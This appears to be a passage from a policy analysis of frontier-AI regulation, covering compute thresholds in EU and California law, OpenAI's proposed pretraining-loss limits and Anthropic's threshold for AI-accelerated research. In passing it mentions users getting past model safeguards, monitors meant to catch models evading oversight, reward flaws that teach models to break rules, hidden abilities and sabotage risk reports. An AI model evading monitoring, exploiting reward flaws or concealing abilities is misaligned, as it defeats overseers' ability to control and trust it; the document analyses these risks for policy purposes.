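The tests may also stop distinguishing between models. METR observes that companies could once use biology benchmarks to help rule out danger because models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of them. If no other test can rule out danger, a policy that requires strong safeguards whenever danger cannot be ruled out will cover every new frontier model, and will distinguish between them no better than a rule that covered them all by name. Trials with people could help distinguish between models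 again, but they are slow. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 laboratory trial was running. METR therefore proposes regular trials, perhaps twice a year, to check the faster benchmarks.

Until 2025, most developers did not measure uplift in people for the models covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which lists such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. For the others, the link between test scores and real help was an assumption.

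A general limit involves guesswork too, because whoever sets one on computing power has to judge how much biological help a model above it would give. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advises regulators to be ready to replace the measure as well as adjust its value.

### What a regulator can do without knowing the size of the risk

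Some measures are useful even without an estimate of the whole chain. In the formula A × p × u × h, reducing any one factor by 90% reduces the total by 90%, whatever the other three are. A regulator can therefore know that blocking a necessary step would make an attack less likely without knowing how likely the attack is. Anthropic names two such measures. Classifiers reduce the help that a model gives, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what their customers request.

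A general limit on training compute would miss these opportunities. It would treat a model with classifiers the same as a copy without them, because both used the same amount, even though the one with classifiers gives much less help with weapons. The limit would also hold back a model's work in medicine and programming along with its dangerous uses, and it might not cover a smaller model built specially for biology.

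The 90% figure assumes that blocked users cannot get the same help elsewhere, which may be far from true. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of novices with models reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards. Most of them used models released before Anthropic's level 3 protections, so this finding is weak evidence about the newer classifiers. But someone blocked by one company's classifier can turn to another company's model, so even a classifier that works perfectly on one model may reduce the total risk only slightly.

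DNA screening has an advantage here because it applies whichever AI model the customer has used, if any. It also doesn't require anyone to judge which models are dangerous. With classifiers, someone has to decide which models must have them, and that decision depends on the uncertain link between a model's test scores and how much help the model really gives.

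## Training-compute thresholds and the change in how models are built

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which AI models and companies are subject to extra safety duties. Their thresholds are among the simplest rules in AI law, since a company can calculate its training compute without estimating a model's risks. But AI companies have changed how they build models since lawmakers set the thresholds, so the thresholds show how a simple rule performs after a regime shift.

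### What the two laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Under Recital 111, the total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total includes operations used for the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

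The Californian duties fall on companies, and a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a frontier model. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model it releases. A smaller developer only has to publish a high-level transparency report.

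Lawmakers had practical reasons to choose compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must favour ones that let companies know early whether the law covers them, are simple to apply and allow outside verification. Compute does well on the first two of these criteria.

Training compute was also a good guide to ability because it used to be the main influence on what a model could do. A few large laboratories did a few very long training runs, and the results defined the frontier (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). Heim and Koessler rely on the same correlation when they defend compute as an initial filter.

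### What has changed

Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning to build models. Both laws count the computation it uses, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may not add the same amount or kind of ability as one used for pretraining. Some evidence suggests that it adds more. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general ability had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, though the timing alone does not prove that this shift caused the faster growth.

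Developers also let models use more computation after training, when they answer questions or carry out tasks. Neither threshold includes this computation. A model that finds a flaw in a program on 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of finding it at least once in 20 independent attempts, with no extra training. Repetition helps most when the model can check whether it has succeeded, as it often can in hacking. It helps less in biology, where a mistake may become apparent only in the laboratory. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or tries repeatedly, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured.

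In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it some of the large one's ability with far less computation. The EU counts the computation used to generate the training data toward the small model's total. California's definition does not mention that computation or the much larger amount used to train the large model. Ansari adds that developers can compress strong models to run on consumer hardware.

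Finally, better methods and data have made training itself more efficient, so a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same ability.

### What a sixfold yearly gain does to a fixed line

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. If an ability costs C operations today, then after t years it costs

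C ÷ 6ᵗ

The table applies this to an ability that takes exactly 10^25 operations to reach at the start. The last column gives the reverse calculation, the number of operations needed at the start to match a later model at the EU's threshold.

| Years later | Cost of the original ability | Starting-year cost of matching a model on the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 |
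| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

A threshold fixed at 10^25 operations therefore becomes more lenient every year, because a model has to be increasingly capable to reach it. An ability that now takes 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, would fall below it in about 15 months. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, the EU would have to halve it roughly every four and a half months.

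The estimate covers only training, so it leaves out the training compute that can be saved by using more computation after training. It tracks general ability on benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly. It also predates the models of 2026.

The yearly factor is also unlikely to be the same for training runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. The calculation above moves towards smaller runs, where such techniques help less, so reaching the original ability after two years may still take more than 2.8 × 10^23 operations.

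The size of the yearly efficiency gain matters a lot because it compounds. If the true gain were threefold, the training compute required after two years would be 1.1 × 10^24 operations. If it were tenfold, the requirement would be 10^23, about one-eleventh as much.

### Frontier models below California's line

Until recently, outsiders could only guess whether efficiency gains had brought leading models below the legal thresholds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about limits on pretraining loss, provides some evidence. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by another Anthropic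 co-founder, Sam McCandlish, cited by the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not frontier models under California's definition, even though some were at the frontier of AI. This is the most direct evidence so far that the compute threshold no longer identifies the models it was meant to cover.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN. Anthropic's largest models may well be above the threshold. One outside estimate, on the forum page *My picture of the present in AI*, is that Claude Mythos took about 10^27 operations to train. If one Claude model is above 10^26, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer and still has to publish its risk framework. The definition would fail more seriously for an efficient new company that had never trained a model above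 the threshold, because California's law would not cover it at all.

The disclosure also casts doubt on how well outsiders can verify compute, which is one of the qualities California's review is supposed to favour. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and after the disclosure considered a figure a quarter as large. One factor of two came from assuming half as much hardware, and the other from assuming 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, since the older chips in this estimate can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast. California's definition counts operations without specifying their precision, so a developer could double or halve its count by changing precision, with the same chips running for the same time.

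Even Anthropic seems to have expected larger training runs. In a comment that Willison quoted, it told the writer Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Later models may have been much bigger than Sonnet, but most of those released in 2026 did not reach 10^26 FLOP.

### The forecast of too many models

Before this disclosure, people worried more that compute thresholds would cover too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) reported that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and two were above 10^26. They forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 would be above 10^26, with a median of 81. Both ranges are meant to have a 90%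 chance of containing the true number.

They reached these figures by projecting how much computation the world would use for AI and then dividing it among models:

- The total grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
- Models for public release receive 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the next two years. The rest goes to running models, research and other uses.
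- Large and small models share the training compute as they did between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The forecast could overcount the models that the EU would regulate, because some will never be sold there and it is unclear whether the law treats image and video generators as general-purpose. It could also undercount them, because the underlying database lists only notable models and companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties.

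Kaplan's disclosure casts doubt on the forecast's last assumption, but it does not refute the forecast, which covers every developer and runs to 2028. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Total spending has grown about as fast as Kumar and Manning expected total compute to grow, yet most of Anthropic's new models took fewer than 10^26 operations. If other companies do the same, the forecast for California's threshold is probably too high. The forecast for the EU's threshold is less likely to be too high, because a company that spreads its compute over several smaller models can end up with more of them above 10^25.

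David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, has objected that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That may be right for the largest models. But some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, and perhaps less than 10^25, so raising the threshold to suit the largest models would exempt them.

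### Too many models and the wrong ones

A training-compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss important ones. Companies spend more on computation each year, so ordinary models begin to exceed the threshold, while better methods let capable models stay below it.

Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations using methods that are two years old, and another trains one with 5 × 10^24 operations using the newest methods. The EU's threshold would cover only the first model, even though the second would be more capable. At a sixfold yearly gain, the newest methods make each operation 36 times as productive, so matching the second model with the old methods would take 1.8 × 10^26 operations, nine times as many as the first developer used.

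Changing the compute threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold low enough to cover the second model also covers the first. The regulator needs to know how good each developer's methods are, which compute does not measure.

How often this happens depends on how much developers differ. If the companies with the best methods also run the largest computations, compute may still rank models quite well within any one year, even though the same amount of compute means something different the next year. Heim and Koessler argue that cutting compute makes a developer's model less capable, which supports this, but only where the methods stay the same. Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari summarises, argues instead that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

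### The estimate inside the simple rule

A compute threshold looks like the leverage ratio because both use a single number. They differ in what they assume. The leverage ratio ignores estimates of how risky each asset is. A compute threshold ignores most facts about a model, but it still depends on an estimate of how much dangerous ability each operation buys. The relationship can be written roughly as

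dangerous ability = w × training compute

where w is the ability gained per operation. This is a simplification, since ability need not rise in proportion to compute, but it shows where the estimate enters. Whoever sets a threshold in operations has to assume a value for w. If Ho and colleagues are right, w rises about sixfold a year, and it also differs between developers.

The leverage ratio has no equivalent of w. If a bank's capital is 4% of its assets, a 4% fall in their value wipes out the capital, as it would have in 1990. The right minimum ratio can change, because the chance of such a fall changes, especially when banks respond to a leverage rule by buying riskier assets. But improvements in banking don't cut the loss that the same capital can absorb to a sixth within a year.

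Bank of England researchers wanted regulators to ignore estimated risk weights because the estimates were unreliable. Their reasoning also counts against a fixed compute threshold, which relies on one such weight that goes out of date. The threshold has no variance because it isn't re-estimated from each new sample, but its bias grows every year.

Defenders of compute thresholds reasonably reply that detailed capability tests also go out of date, as the biology benchmarks did once models beat the experts. The error in a compute threshold at least has a known direction and a roughly known speed, so a regulator can correct for it, for example by lowering the threshold to a sixth of its value each year. But such a schedule works only while progress is steady. The speed-up in 2024 would have upset it, and so would a further shift from training to computation at the time of use, which no change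 to the training threshold would capture.

### Compute as a first filter

The main defence of compute thresholds is that they only decide which models deserve a closer look. Ansari draws on the literature, including critics of thresholds, and similarly concludes that training compute remains useful for screening but cannot be the whole system of regulation. If thresholds are only a first filter, the forecast of 165 models above the EU's threshold is not a strong objection to their accuracy, because false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

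Missing models that should be covered is the serious problem, so the EU's lower threshold is the better filter. It may still catch many of the Claude models that fall below California's threshold, but Kaplan did not say how far below 10^26 they were. It is less reliable for developers who trail the leaders. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone build a biological weapon. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, another developer could match that model's general ability eighteen months later with about a fifteenth of the compute, and the smaller training run would not make the danger any smaller.

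The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous. California's definition of a frontier model does not allow this. The state's heaviest duties also apply only to companies that meet both the compute and the revenue test. A filter meant to avoid misses would do better to require only one. The Bank's decision tree worked that way, raising a red flag if a bank failed either of its first two questions.

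A poor filter also limits what a regulator can learn. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But companies that never cross the compute threshold have no duty to report, so the law will produce the least evidence about the models the threshold misses. Even companies that cross it must report only incidents that meet a separate test. According to Mission Local, the state said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

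### Updating the line, or tying it to the frontier

Both governments expected to revise their numbers. The EU can move its threshold up or down, as Kumar and Manning note. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues for defining, measuring and updating the EU threshold, though even this covers only training. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that, but only the Legislature can change the definition. At a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold that was right at one review would be six times too high by the next, and 36 times too high if the Legislature took another year to act.

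It is also unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents the yearly review as a response to the risk that more and more developers will cross the threshold. That concern would lead the Legislature to raise it, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that it would newly cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. This keeps the annual number from growing, but it may worsen the problem of missed models. If the largest run so far took 10^27 operations, the threshold would now be 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would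 again fall below it.

A threshold that rises over time also stops covering dangerous abilities that it once covered. Suppose it starts at 10^25 operations and rises by a factor of 4.5 each year, in the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning give for the past growth of frontier training runs. After two years it would be about 2 × 10^26. An ability that required 10^25 operations at the start would by then require 2.8 × 10^23, so the threshold would be about 700 times too high to cover it.

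Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. A single number cannot both single out the newest models, whose abilities nobody understands yet, and catch every model that can help build a weapon, because the first purpose requires a threshold that rises with the frontier and the second requires one that falls as training gets cheaper. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to state the outcome they want before they design a threshold, but the two laws can be read as serving either purpose. California's Department of Technology has to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, yet the law's stated concern is catastrophe, which an older kind of model might also cause.

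California may come to rely less on the compute threshold. In November 2026 the state's Governor announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* that include baseline standards for all AI companies, however much compute they use. Such standards would be closer to the leverage ratio, because nobody would have to estimate how capable a given amount of compute makes a model. They would not identify which models need stronger safeguards, so the recommendations propose independent testing during training, development and deployment to do that.

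## The 2026 proposal to limit pretraining loss

A compute threshold goes out of date because better methods get more ability out of each operation. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, avoids this problem because better methods lower the loss even if the developer uses no more compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

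The European and Californian compute thresholds trigger extra duties, but this rule would stop a company from training a better base model, at least for a time. A limit like this is a more demanding use of a simple rule than a trigger is.

Only part of the rule is simple. A single number could determine when a company has to stop, but someone has to judge when it may continue. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour. Commenting on Davidmanheim's forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

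### How the measure works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a loss. For each token in a test text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next. Then average the negative natural logarithms over all *N* tokens:

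log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 20% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, so the log-perplexity is 0.84. A better model that gave them 60%, 30% and 80% would score 0.65, and a model that gave every token 100% would score zero.

OpenAI measures this loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. By the formula, the typical probability (geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%.

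### Why loss might track general ability

Pachocki argues that the many techniques used in AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a model that can guess most of a text has to store only what it could not guess. A million tokens would take up about 1.43 million bits at a log-perplexity of 0.99, and 1.10 million at 0.76. Prediction is usually linked to intelligence because the easy regularities in a text soon run out, and predicting the rest of a difficult program, for example, requires some grasp of what the program does.

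Some independent evidence supports the link. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models. Log-perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, and the choice of material hardly affected the main result. This is reassuring, since critics had worried that OpenAI's figures improved partly because its recent models train on more code.

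Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to using it as a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the newest point on the curve, an unreleased model from November 2026, has a much lower loss than earlier models and a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

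### A fixed limit on a falling curve

Pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

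A fixed limit gives much less warning at the later rate. Suppose the best model is at 0.76 and companies agree to stop at 0.70. They would have taken 2.7 years to reach that limit at the earlier rate, but would take less than five months at the later rate. Companies that agreed on a limit in 2025 and expected to have years to build better monitors would have reached it long before the monitors were ready.

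Even the earlier rate is an average over uneven steps. The fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 equals more than three and a half years of progress at 0.022 a year, though the two models came out within about a year of each other. OpenAI's loss then barely changed for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecast based on any one of these periods would have been badly wrong about the next.

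The recent acceleration could be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. That was well before 2026, so the change could distort the early part of the curve but cannot explain the recent drop.

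Choosing the limit is also hard. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that companies may not be testing for them today. The problems he lists include the measure's detachment from practical evaluations and its unknown floor. Loss cannot fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, but nobody knows how low it can go. The limit could therefore be near the end of what pretraining can achieve or near the middle. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss that better models could still remove if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if the floor is 0.30.

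### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. He compared loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, on which higher is better. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 |
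| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Loss ranks o3 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order, which is a bigger problem for the proposal. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher.

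Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, and the four OpenAI models' losses differ by at most 0.028, whereas OpenAI's models have improved by more than 0.19 since GPT-3.5. Loss is a better guide over that wider range. But companies would set a limit just beyond the best existing models, so the rule would have to distinguish between models with similar losses, which it did badly in these examples.

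A limit could also have failed to restrict years of progress. If companies had agreed in 2023 never to go below a pretraining loss of 0.85, the agreement would have permitted every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.2. During that time, OpenAI moved from a chatbot to reasoning models.

Ivanov estimates how fast this error grows. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight reasoning models. About 52% of progress (plausible range 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued if nobody had improved on the best existing loss. He concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the same holds for the leading closed models, which he says is far from certain.

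The dependence on release date is similar to a problem with compute thresholds. A given loss meant more ability in July 2026 than in January 2025, so a fixed limit becomes more lenient every year. Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In this one respect it is a worse measure than compute, because the European and Californian definitions both count operations used for reinforcement learning.

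### Comparing one developer with another

A common limit requires loss figures that are comparable across companies, and OpenAI's are not yet. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get a lower loss per token without being any better.

For example, suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. The first model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,200, so their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.75. A limit of 0.80 would stop the second model and permit the first.

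Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim accepted that the wording allowed for the adjustment, but thought a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

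A second difference would remain. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and one company's code may be more predictable than another's. Kaplan therefore says that outsiders can compare how fast the companies' loss curves fall but not their levels, which a limit depends on. The companies would need a shared test set. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). None exists yet, and according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's essays name no outside body to check the results.

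### What happens once the limit binds

All the evidence so far comes from a time when researchers tried to make loss as low as possible because they wanted better models, and no company gained from a high loss. Under a limit, a company would want to report the highest loss it could for a given level of ability. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. Loss could stop being a reliable indicator of ability in two ways, which need different remedies.

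Kaplan's second objection is that a company could raise its model's loss without making the model weaker, which he thinks would cost the company almost nothing. Loss is an average over every token in the test, including many unrelated to any dangerous ability, so a model can do worse on the test and remain just as capable. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agree that companies could game the measure, but they consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. Davidmanheim likewise thinks that most of the plausible alternatives would be easier to game.

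Auditors could catch much of this. Larsen and colleagues suggest that they read the training code and data, and give a model some extra training to bring out any ability that its developer has hidden. Cases without clear cheating are harder. A company might change its training objective or the way it splits text for good technical reasons, and also raise its measured loss. The auditors would then have to judge whether the measure still meant the same thing, so applying a limit based on one number would come to depend on a detailed technical examination.

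A company could also report its loss honestly and improve its models by other means. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path." Because reinforcement learning rewards results, a flaw in the task or the scoring can teach a model to break rules. Anthropic has thousands of these training tasks, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

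American banks may have reacted to their leverage ratio in a similar way, by buying riskier assets that required no more capital. In both cases a company can obey the rule while the risk moves to something the rule doesn't cover. More careful auditing doesn't help, because the reported number is already correct.

The harm would depend on how much companies shifted to reinforcement learning. By Ivanov's figures, a limit would remove about 6.4 points of progress a year (13.3 minus 6.9). If a point gained through reinforcement learning is twice as dangerous as one gained through pretraining, the limit would do more harm than good once extra reinforcement learning replaced more than half of the lost progress. Nobody has measured the relative danger or how much of the lost progress companies would replace. Kaplan shows that the shift is possible and gives a reason to fear it, but he does not establish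 that a limit would make AI more dangerous overall.

Companies had already obtained large gains from reinforcement learning when nothing restricted pretraining, and a limit on pretraining loss would give them a stronger reason to pursue more. Loss would still measure the quality of a base model, but without additional safeguards it would become a steadily worse guide to what the finished model could do, which the limit is meant to control.

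A second simple limit, a ceiling on total training compute, could close part of the gap, because extra reinforcement learning would count toward it. This would restrict the shift to reinforcement learning that a loss limit encourages. The loss limit would still be needed to cover better pretraining methods, which a compute ceiling misses. Neither limit would prevent gains from more efficient reinforcement learning, so the finished model would still need to be tested. Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes measuring a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's wording, "perplexity and other measurements", is broad enough to include these.

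### Unused advances and the case for a limit anyway

Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI down.

Apart from gaming, their main worry is what they call an overhang. A limit on trained models does not stop researchers from discovering better ways to train them. The discoveries accumulate unused, and a company can apply them all at once if it breaks the limit or the limit is relaxed. If training efficiency kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, about sixfold a year, a company that resumed after a year could get six times as much from the same compute. Someone who stole or leaked the methods in the meantime could use them without waiting.

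The sudden jump would undermine the limit's purpose, which is to give monitoring time to catch up. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before it. Some overhangs might never be released, because the limit could last or companies could lift it gradually. They add that almost every way of slowing AI down creates an overhang, and that this one is a little smaller than under a cap on all abilities, because reinforcement learning could continue.

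They call the proposal incomplete because of that same freedom. They think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for further training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build even more capable systems despite the limit. But they see this as a reason to add restrictions, not to reject the first one. Companies could start with a limit on loss, learn how it fails and amend it. A weak standard might crowd out a better one, but they think the benefit of having any agreed standard probably outweighs that risk.

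They propose the limit because they believe that AI development should slow down now, since safety and security measures are inadequate. For that purpose, it matters little that a limit stops GPT-4.5 and permits o3, or that nobody knows whether 0.70 is the right number, as long as progress slows. But both are serious faults for a regulator who wants to stop dangerous models and leave safe ones alone.

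*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, including through research, instead of limiting how capable their models become. This would slow both the discovery and the use of new methods, so fewer would accumulate. Westover and Sheffield designed their definition to still cover work that companies rearrange or relabel to escape it, and they preferred counting some harmless work as risky to missing work that speeds up AI progress.

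The simplest version would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield accept that it would meet their basic requirements, including resistance to gaming, since a company would not gain by relabelling its work. They chose a more detailed definition anyway, mainly because the simplest one would give companies no separate compute allowance for making AI safer.

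## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

A limit on pretraining loss would leave companies free to turn existing models into AI researchers, as Larsen and colleagues feared. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for roughly this danger. The threshold is a detailed rule because Anthropic has to combine benchmarks, internal records and forecasts to decide whether it has met it. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, one day after stating that its newest model had not.

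### What the threshold measures

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on how fast the company's models improve:

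acceleration = current yearly gain in capability ÷ baseline yearly gain

Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. It must compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automated research, and not just more staff or compute, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

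Anthropic has changed the definition several times. In March 2025, it split the threshold into one for automating entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration, according to the history on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0, in February 2026, used progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of capability progress, not researchers' productivity. Its August risk report lists a further update.

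Whether the threshold is met can depend on which period is used as the baseline. Epoch AI found that AI's general ability grew almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. A company improving at 1.9 times its 2024–2025 pace could therefore be improving at more than three times its pace before April 2024, although AI may have contributed little to the 2024 speed-up.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic alignment tests and further risk reports open to outside review. Zinner notes that the policy separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The plans do not include a pause in development, though the April revision states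 that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

### Evidence from inside the company

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it could prepare the report without first settling whether a model had crossed the threshold.

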